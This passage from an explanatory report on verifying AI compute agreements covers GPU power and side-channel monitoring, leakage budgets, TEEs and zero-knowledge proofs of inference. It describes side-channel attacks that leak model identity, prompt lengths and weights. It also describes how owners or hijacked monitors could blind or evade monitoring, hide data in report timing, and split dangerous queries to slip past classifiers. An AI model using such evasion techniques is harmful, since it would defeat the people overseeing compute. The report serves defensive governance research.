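Coarse performance counters can be much safer than detailed ones. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings from each GPU once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, without seeing weights or data. The result depends on hardware that stops the owner from falsifying these readings. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier work that used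 more detailed counters to infer which experts a model had used.

A verifier can measure power with its own sensor outside the chip, which makes the readings harder to forge. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it was not trained on.

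*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe continuously and raised an alarm when the current did not match the owner's declared work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The test used one GPU and a small model with 168 million parameters. The monitor also required recordings of the permitted work, and an owner who secretly ran training during those recordings could blind it without causing any false alarms.

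An outsider who obtained the same power readings could learn just as quickly that training had begun, and may not need the monitoring system to do so. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated data to examine whether one meter on a whole site could reveal training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden computation is consistent with a power record, but does not identify the type of work.

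A false alarm might also force an owner to reveal confidential work to clear itself. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 a day, though the rate is based on a single alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, instead of revealing the work, the owner could show the verifier a harmless program that triggers the same alarm.

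A sensitive probe next to a chip may pick up much more than the type of work the chip is doing. *ModelSpy*, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, recovered complete model architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at a distance of several metres. *Kraken* (2026) extracted neural network parameters from such emissions at close range. From farther away, it detected leakage from a language model on an RTX 4090, but detecting leakage is much easier than recovering a large model's weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates how to recover prompts and answers from small devices that run language models locally. A verifier's probe would be well placed for attacks like these, so its supplier should have to show that it cannot record more than the agreed signal.

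### Three experiments on leaks

Three recent experiments show how much an attacker can learn without breaking any encryption. None of them tested a monitoring system, so they show what kinds of leak to look for but don't measure how much a particular monitor would reveal.

Song, Cao and colleagues spied on a language model from a different GPU in the same server (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, November 2026). The two GPUs had no direct link, but both used the server's main memory through the same controller. When the victim's GPU wrote to that memory, the attacker's own reads took slightly longer. The attacker only had to rent the second GPU and run ordinary code, without administrator rights or access to the victim's data.

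Two cooperating programs could use these delays as a covert channel, a deliberate way of smuggling data past a barrier. They sent 20 bits per second with almost no errors. The attacker also estimated the length of the model's answers without the victim's cooperation. These estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when the lengths were set in advance and the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. The attacker identified these start and end points in six of nine trials with the larger models. When a model could stop by itself, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

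Length sometimes revealed whether the model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are short. The highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on answers) was 95.5%, but this was for a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused.

The attack also failed against an unmodified production system for serving models, where the attacker did no better than guessing. That system wrote to memory in short bursts, whereas the leak required a sustained flow of about 2 GB per second. Cloud companies can nearly eliminate the leak by putting customers on separate memory controllers, which reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. This gives them less freedom in how they fill their servers.

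Information can also leak between partitions of a single GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU among customers and is supposed to isolate them from one another. In October 2026, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh studied it in *PAGE404* on Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All the partitions share these counters and the driver that moves the data, so activity in one partition affects another.

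The attacker needed an ordinary user account in another partition of the same GPU. Cooperating programs sent about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A spy working alone identified which of 20 language models the victim was running, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the team trained the classifier on one cloud provider's machines and tested it on another's. The spy also estimated the combined length of prompts and answers with an average error of 4.6 tokens, in a test with only 20 prompts and a one-billion-parameter model.

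Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack does not require a shared NVLink connection. Nvidia is right that the spy did not recover weights or text, but a state in a treaty may want to hide even coarse facts, such as which model a military site runs. The researchers recommend giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver.

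Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) considered an attacker who only needs to watch encrypted internet traffic, without access to the computer. The attacker could be an internet provider, a government or a person on the same Wi-Fi network. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each message.

The researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 phrasings, each repeated 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the traffic. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they found with how many of their alarms were correct. The researchers also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer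 could find at least 5–20% of these conversations for 17 models without any false alarms.

The data cannot establish that last claim. Even if a classifier had made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. An observer who found 20% of the target conversations would then raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively. The experiment is better evidence that traffic reveals topics than that a government could reliably identify individual speakers in a whole population.

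A monitor could have the same weakness if it sent an encrypted report after every training step. An observer who couldn't read the reports could still count the steps and see when the run ended.

### A leakage budget

A verifier can limit these risks by working out the most data that each channel could carry:

bits per day = bits per reading × readings per second × 86,400

A 12-bit power reading taken 1,000 times a second produces about 1.04 billion bits a day (12 × 1,000 × 86,400), or roughly 130 MB. The table compares this rate with those of other channels and gives the time each would need to send the one-trillion-parameter model or a 256-bit encryption key.

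| Channel | Most it can carry in a day | Time to send the 1 TB model | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail verdict a day | 1 bit | 22 billion years | 256 days |
| Nine counter readings a second, at 16 bits each | 1.6 MB | About 1,800 years | 2 seconds |
| A 12-bit power reading, 1,000 times a second | 130 MB | 21 years | 0.02 seconds |
| A 16-bit power reading, about 200,000 times a second, as in Kimpson's experiment | 35 GB | 29 days | Under 0.001 seconds |

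All these figures are upper limits, because a channel could reach them only if every bit carried part of the secret, and most real readings are predictable or noisy. A power reading does not normally contain the weights. To leak them this way, someone would have to run a program that encoded them in the chip's power use, and the receiver would have to know the encoding.

The length and type of a training run, by contrast, could be visible immediately, without an insider's help. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, which even the 20-bit-per-second channel that Song and colleagues built could send in 13 seconds. Fine-tuned models can also take less data to steal because, as *Kraken* notes, the developer may have changed only a small set of weights in a public model. If that set has 50 million 8-bit weights, the 130 MB channel could carry it in about nine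 hours.

The budget also has to cover every device, whereas the 21 years in the table assumes a single meter. If 100,000 GPUs each had a channel carrying 130 MB a day, together they could carry 13 TB a day, enough to leak the whole model in under two hours. This too is an extreme case, because an attacker would have to control all of the GPUs and divide the work among them.

A daily verdict carries only 1 bit if the monitor can choose nothing else about the report. If a hijacked monitor could choose the second at which it reported, the timing could add about 16 bits a day. Some digital signatures include random numbers, which could hide hundreds more bits. A strict design would fix the time and length of each report and use a signature that doesn't let the monitor choose random numbers.

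### What defences cost the verifier

Padding makes messages look alike by adding meaningless data. After McDonald and Bar Or warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to chatbot messages. In a test on one model, this only reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending decoy messages had a similar effect on another model but typically increased traffic two- to threefold. Monitoring reports are easier to protect because they are small and don't have to arrive instantly. The monitor can send the same number of bytes at the same time every day without depriving the verifier of evidence.

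Padding the AI work itself could interfere with verification. When Song and colleagues made the victim use a constant 256 MB or so of the server's memory, whatever it was doing, their attacker could only guess. If an owner similarly added dummy calculations so that spies could not recognise training, the verifier might not be able to recognise it from power readings either, and could then mistake an honest owner protecting its secrets for a cheat.

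A constant-time program takes the same time whatever secret it handles. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to perform its cryptography without revealing anything through timing or power. This may slow the processor a little, but the verifier loses no evidence about the AI chip. Making the AI chip itself run at a constant speed and power would add much more overhead and would remove the patterns that distinguish training from inference.

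Coarser readings seem to weaken detection mainly when the owner disguises the workload. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one in every 256 samples barely affected their classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari needed only one set of readings a second. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught just 43% of cases of the hardest disguise, in which the owner trained a small set of added weights and mixed this with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's faster probe caught 48–88% of cases of a similar disguise, and at least 98% with an extra test for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights. The two studies used different workloads and hardware, so this comparison is rough.

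Delaying access to logs protects secrets that lose their value quickly. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access to detailed logs only after a set period, so that developers worry less about revealing their latest methods. The owner could hand over a fingerprint of each log immediately, so that any later change to the log would be detectable. However, a regulator who had to wait three months might discover a forbidden run only after it had finished. Delay also does little to protect a patient's medical history or the location of a military site, which may be as sensitive in three months as they are today.

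## Choosing how much to reveal: verifiability against privacy

Delaying access changes when a verifier sees sensitive data, but a scheme's designers also have to decide how much the verifier ever sees. Showing it more reduces its reliance on hardware that it cannot check by other means, but also gives it records that could do more harm if someone stole or misused them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

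As a hypothetical example, suppose a dishonest owner has a 20% chance of getting the hardware to sign a false report, which would fool a verifier who sees only the report. If the verifier also gets the logs, and these expose three-quarters of false reports, the owner's chance of fooling the verifier falls to 5%. But if the logs are worth $10 billion to a rival, and a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing them from the verifier, even an honest owner faces an expected loss of $200 million a year.

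The trade-off is milder when the verifier already knows the secret. If satellites have photographed a data centre, reporting its location reveals little. The trade-off is most severe when the evidence reveals much more than the question requires, because an owner can then look guilty when it is protecting a different secret. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. Investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier.

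### Full logs for an auditor

The most revealing design gives an auditor the full logs of a training run, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model. The auditor checks these against fingerprints that the hardware signed. If a regulator suspects that a developer used a banned virology dataset, the auditor can search the training data for it. The auditor can also investigate suspicious activity that the hardware's designers didn't anticipate.

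An owner who has broken the recording hardware's security can attach valid fingerprints to an invented history. But the auditor still has the files and can test whether they are consistent with each other, for example by rerunning part of the training and comparing the result with the next saved model. Breaking the hardware has little effect on secrecy, which depends on the auditor's staff and computers.

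Microsoft and Huawei already accept limited versions of this by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues point out that the main difficulty is that nobody can wipe an inspector's memory. They suggest barring inspectors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. They also describe inspectors living in isolation for years, but consider this unworkable in most cases. In the strictest version, an inspector in a sealed building could send out only one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside.

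### A signed verdict from a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor could send that single bit without a human inspector. Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. The processor counts the operations in each run and signs either "within the limit" or "over the limit". The verifier checks the signature without learning the count.

The verifier also has nothing to compare the verdict with. An owner who copies the signing key or feeds the processor false data can make a forbidden run look lawful. Copying the key does not by itself expose the developer's secrets. But an attacker who takes over the whole processor can read whatever it reads, although a strict leakage budget would limit how fast those secrets could get out.

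### Nuclear instruments that show only pass or fail

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Before dismantling a warhead, a state may want to prove that the container holds a real one, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an information barrier for such inspections, a sealed instrument that takes the detailed measurements but shows the inspector only a red or green light. It could check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

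The host fears that the instrument will store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector fears that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead. The inspector cannot take the instrument away to examine it afterwards, because the host will not let it leave once it has measured a real warhead.

One remedy is to build several identical instruments, from which the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. This makes it risky for the host to tamper with many instruments, but does not help if the inspector's experts can't recognise the fault. Britain and Norway also worked together on a deliberately simple instrument that both sides could understand. That approach is harder to copy for a guarantee processor that classifies AI workloads, which would be much more complicated.

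In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. The host sends neutrons through the warhead onto detectors that it has secretly preloaded with counts. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector. The host preloads that detector with 700, for a total of 1,000, and loads each of the others to reach the same total. A genuine warhead therefore produces 1,000 at every detector, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape. A fake that lets 450 neutrons reach the first detector would produce 1,150 there.

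The host could cheat by loading the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind the container and which goes behind a warhead already known to be real. The inspector can then read the detectors directly, without trusting a sealed computer to hide the measurements.

### Evaluating a model inside a TEE

Sometimes both sides have a secret. A regulator may have 1,000 confidential questions that test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights private. They could run the test in a TEE:

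1. Both sides review the program that will run the test.
2. The TEE loads the program and sends each side an attestation report.
3. If the report is correct, the developer releases the key to the encrypted weights and the regulator releases the key to the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, announces only whether the model gave fewer than 50 harmful answers, and erases the weights and questions.

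A broken trusted execution environment (TEE) can make test results unreliable and leak confidential information. A developer that holds the machine could read the test questions, train the model to pass them, or forge the result. A regulator that holds it could copy the model's weights.

A working TEE can also leak secrets if one side chooses its questions to extract them. Harack and colleagues describe a test that compares a state's declarations about its electricity grid with a rival's intelligence estimates. The rival could choose its estimates so that the answers reveal secrets about the grid, and the answers might show the state how much the rival's spies know. The parties therefore need to limit both the number of questions and the length of each answer. They also need a way to check any secret part of the test, since that part could contain code for stealing the weights.

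Speed is a smaller problem. The table shows how much confidential computing slowed Nvidia's B200 GPUs in experiments by Asad and Grunseid.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with improved software | Usually under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on four GPUs, with long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, with long answers | About 3% |
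| Inference on eight GPUs, with short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The rows use different models, so they are only roughly comparable. Long answers had 2,048 tokens and short ones had 256. A multiple-choice safety test would probably be nearer the slow end, but even a 14% delay hardly matters for a test run a few times a year.

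It matters more for continuous monitoring of a large training run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, and confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a network card and a GPU's memory. Confidential mode also turns off detailed profiling of the GPU's work, because the profiles could leak protected data. A verifier who wanted those readings would have to get them another way.

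### Recomputing samples at a neutral site

Harack and colleagues propose splitting the work between two data centres that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. The owner runs its AI at one site, where the hardware gives the verifier fingerprints of the code, data and results. The owner later encrypts the original data and sends it to the other site, in neutral territory, where a protected program checks that it matches the fingerprints and follows the rules. Only the result of this check leaves the neutral site, which then deletes the data.

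The verifier could check a training run by having part of it recomputed. Suppose the run has a million steps. After the owner hands over the fingerprints, the verifier picks 300 steps at random. For each one, the neutral site loads the model as it was before that step, repeats the calculation and compares the result. As with random inspections of devices, this would probably catch an owner who invented 1% of the steps, but not one who invented only a hundred of them.

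The repeated calculation may not match the original exactly, because GPUs can round numbers differently. So the verifier has to allow small differences, and Harack and colleagues warn that an owner might hide data in digits that look like rounding noise.

Recomputation makes false fingerprints less useful, because an invented step still has to produce the right result. But an owner who has compromised the hardware at its own site could do forbidden work without creating any fingerprints, and the neutral site would have nothing to check. An attacker who compromises the neutral site's hardware could forge results and steal any data sent there. Checking only a sample of training steps does little to protect the model from this theft, because repeating even one step normally requires all the weights.

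The country that hosts the neutral site could also seize it. Using sites in several countries would give the parties a second opinion, but would create more places where the weights could be stolen. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres housed in shipping containers for armed forces that want to hide their computers. Inspectors could check and seal a container before the owner moved it to a secret location.

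The fingerprints could come from TEEs in existing AI chips or from new network equipment. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce such equipment in as little as several months, which looks optimistic beside Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years for a network card with a guarantee processor. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that civilian data centres would need years of work to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

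### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, using mathematics where the preloaded detectors use neutrons. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it could then send a proof that this model produced the answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having to trust the company's chips.

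Harack and colleagues called this impractical at scale in 2025, but costs have since fallen. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check.

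Creating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Proving all the work of 1,000 GPUs would therefore take at least 72,000 additional GPUs. Proving one request in 1,000 would add 7–9% to the total GPU time. The verifier would have to choose the requests at random after the company had committed to its answers. Otherwise, the company could behave well only when it expected a check.

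Current systems each give up something else:

- FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In two tests, this version's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.
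- Sable, Solberg's own system, proves every token of a reply and takes 41–50 times as long as running the model. But it works on models of 30–32 billion parameters, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.
- Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, checks random parts of a model's normal computation, so the company doesn't have to run a special version. The default settings accept an answer even if just under half of the computation is wrong. Reducing that to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples and raises the cost of proving by about as much.

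A much faster method gives up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's method took milliseconds, but each proof contained some of the model's weights and intermediate results.

Proofs about training are less advanced. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), answering one 512-token challenge took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

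A proof also covers only the work the company declares. Song notes that a proof shows the company has a valid record of a computation, regardless of which GPU did the work. A company could provide a valid proof for every answer it gives to customers while secretly training a forbidden model on other chips.

To limit this, a verifier can check how the chips' time was used. Suppose a developer has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and its records and proofs account for 7 million, leaving at most 200,000 unexplained. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, the unexplained time allows about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The calculation works only if the verifier has a complete list of the developer's chips and knows how long the declared work should take. Inspections are therefore still necessary, even though zero-knowledge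 proofs reduce the need to trust hardware.

### What a hardware failure costs in each design

| Design | What the verifier sees | What is lost if the hardware is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs to an auditor | Code, data and saved models | Some of the truth, because the auditor can still check whether the files fit together |
| Signed verdict | Pass or fail | Truth if the attacker has only the key; both if it controls the processor |
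| Evaluation inside a TEE | An agreed score | Both |
| Sampled recomputation | Pass or fail for each sample | Truth about unrecorded work if the owner's site is broken; both if the neutral site is broken |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof of one statement | Neither through the proof itself, though a thief could still steal weights from the developer's machine |

Flawed software could still undermine a zero-knowledge proof. FlashProve's designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and does not reveal secret information, but Pogorelec reports that the designers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match.

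A TEE has low overhead, but its failure does the most damage. That risk may be acceptable for a regulator that tests a model once a year on a machine that both sides guard. A TEE is a poor choice for a treaty if one state keeps the machine and would gain a lot from reading the other's tests. Zero-knowledge proofs suit spot checks on answers from a declared model, but they are not yet ready to verify a frontier training run.

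### Keeping prompts from the operator

A developer may be willing to show a verifier its users' prompts, even if the users object. Confidential inference is meant to prevent this by running the model in a TEE where the company operating the service can't read the prompts.

Apple introduced a well-known example, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone first checks that the server's software appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. An outside company relays the request to hide the user's internet address. Apple says the server deletes the data after answering and gives Apple's staff no way to look inside. Researchers can download the software and search it for flaws. Meta and Google announced similar services in 2025.

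Users still have to trust the hardware. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and owns the servers, so the public log would not help if Apple secretly built a chip that reported false measurements. Apple tries to address this by photographing each server's components before sealing it, while an outside observer monitors the process. On other services, the operator could have broken the TEE and be reading prompts without users being able to tell.

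Confidential inference also makes misuse harder to detect. An ordinary AI company can scan conversations, keep suspicious ones and look for links between accounts. Suppose someone divides a plan for a biological weapon into 20 harmless-looking questions and asks them from five accounts. An investigator at an ordinary company might see the pattern, but a confidential service that deletes each conversation and hides the user's identity has no records to connect the questions. The model can still refuse a dangerous question, but each of these might look innocent by itself.

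### Alerts from inside the TEE

One compromise is to put a classifier in the TEE with the model. The classifier scans every conversation but alerts the operator only to those it classifies as dangerous. Most conversations stay private if false alarms are rare.

Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them someone is seeking help with a serious crime. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 900 correct alerts and about a million false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is correct.

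A second classifier would help. If it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and only 1% of the false ones, 810 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones remain. Staff could review that many, but more than nine in ten of the conversations they opened would be innocent. The result could be worse, because the two classifiers may make the same mistakes. For example, a crime novelist's questions might trigger false alerts from both.

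The harm from a false alarm depends on what the TEE releases. If it only blocks the answer, the novelist is annoyed but nobody reads the conversation. If it releases a daily count of alerts, the operator can notice a rise in dangerous requests without seeing who made them. If it releases the text and the user's name, the operator can investigate, but 10,000 innocent people lose their privacy every day. The TEE should therefore normally block answers and count alerts, and release text only for a narrow category of threats and after stronger evidence than a single alert.

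People may object strongly even to a narrow system, as Apple found. In 2021 it planned to have iPhones check photos against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Apple's staff could have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that governments could later demand that Apple search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Matching known images is much easier than judging what someone intends to do with a chatbot's answer.

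The same objection applies to a classifier in a TEE, because whoever controls its updates could make it search for political dissent. A public log would show that the classifier had changed, but not necessarily what it now looked for. Publishing the classifier would let outsiders check this, but it would also let criminals practise evading it. A compromise is to keep the classifier secret but let several independent groups test it on political, medical and other sensitive conversations, and require their approval for each update.

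### Disagreements over what to reveal

The flexHEG researchers want to limit what the verifier can see and make the hardware good enough to rely on. Their case therefore depends on future hardware, and Aarne and Petrie accept that developing it will take time. They expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, and consider commercial designs unlikely to be secure enough for high-stakes agreements.

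Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, is more cautious about hardware mechanisms in general, warning that owners may get around them and that chips already in use will lack new functions. In a 2024 study, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could keep records and check customers on regulators' behalf. This approach needs less new hardware and can use information the companies already have, such as how much computing power each customer buys. It works less well when the cloud company is itself the developer under suspicion.

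Civil-liberties concerns are mostly about what happens once a government monitoring system exists. A mechanism that counts operations for a treaty could later report what a dissident group runs on rented GPUs. One safeguard is to leave out hardware that individuals own, and Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. But Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a full exemption would leave a gap in monitoring. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a permanent set of basic rules, a kind of bill of rights for chip owners. Such rules could limit what the hardware can ever report, which would protect users better than a promise not to look at the data.

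Developers have good reasons to keep their weights secret, but secrecy can also hide violations of the rules. Anthropic says that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. It keeps its own models secret, so it also benefits if regulators accept a method that never shows them the weights. That interest does not make the proofs less sound, but a regulator should decide for itself what it needs proved, because a developer may prefer to prove only what is convenient.

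Harack and colleagues suggest combining limited access with deeper investigation. Automated checks would handle routine cases, and human inspectors would see more only if a check's result was unclear or the verifier challenged it. The parties would need to agree in advance on how often the verifier could raise challenges and what the inspectors could see. Otherwise, a verifier could keep challenging results until it had seen everything.
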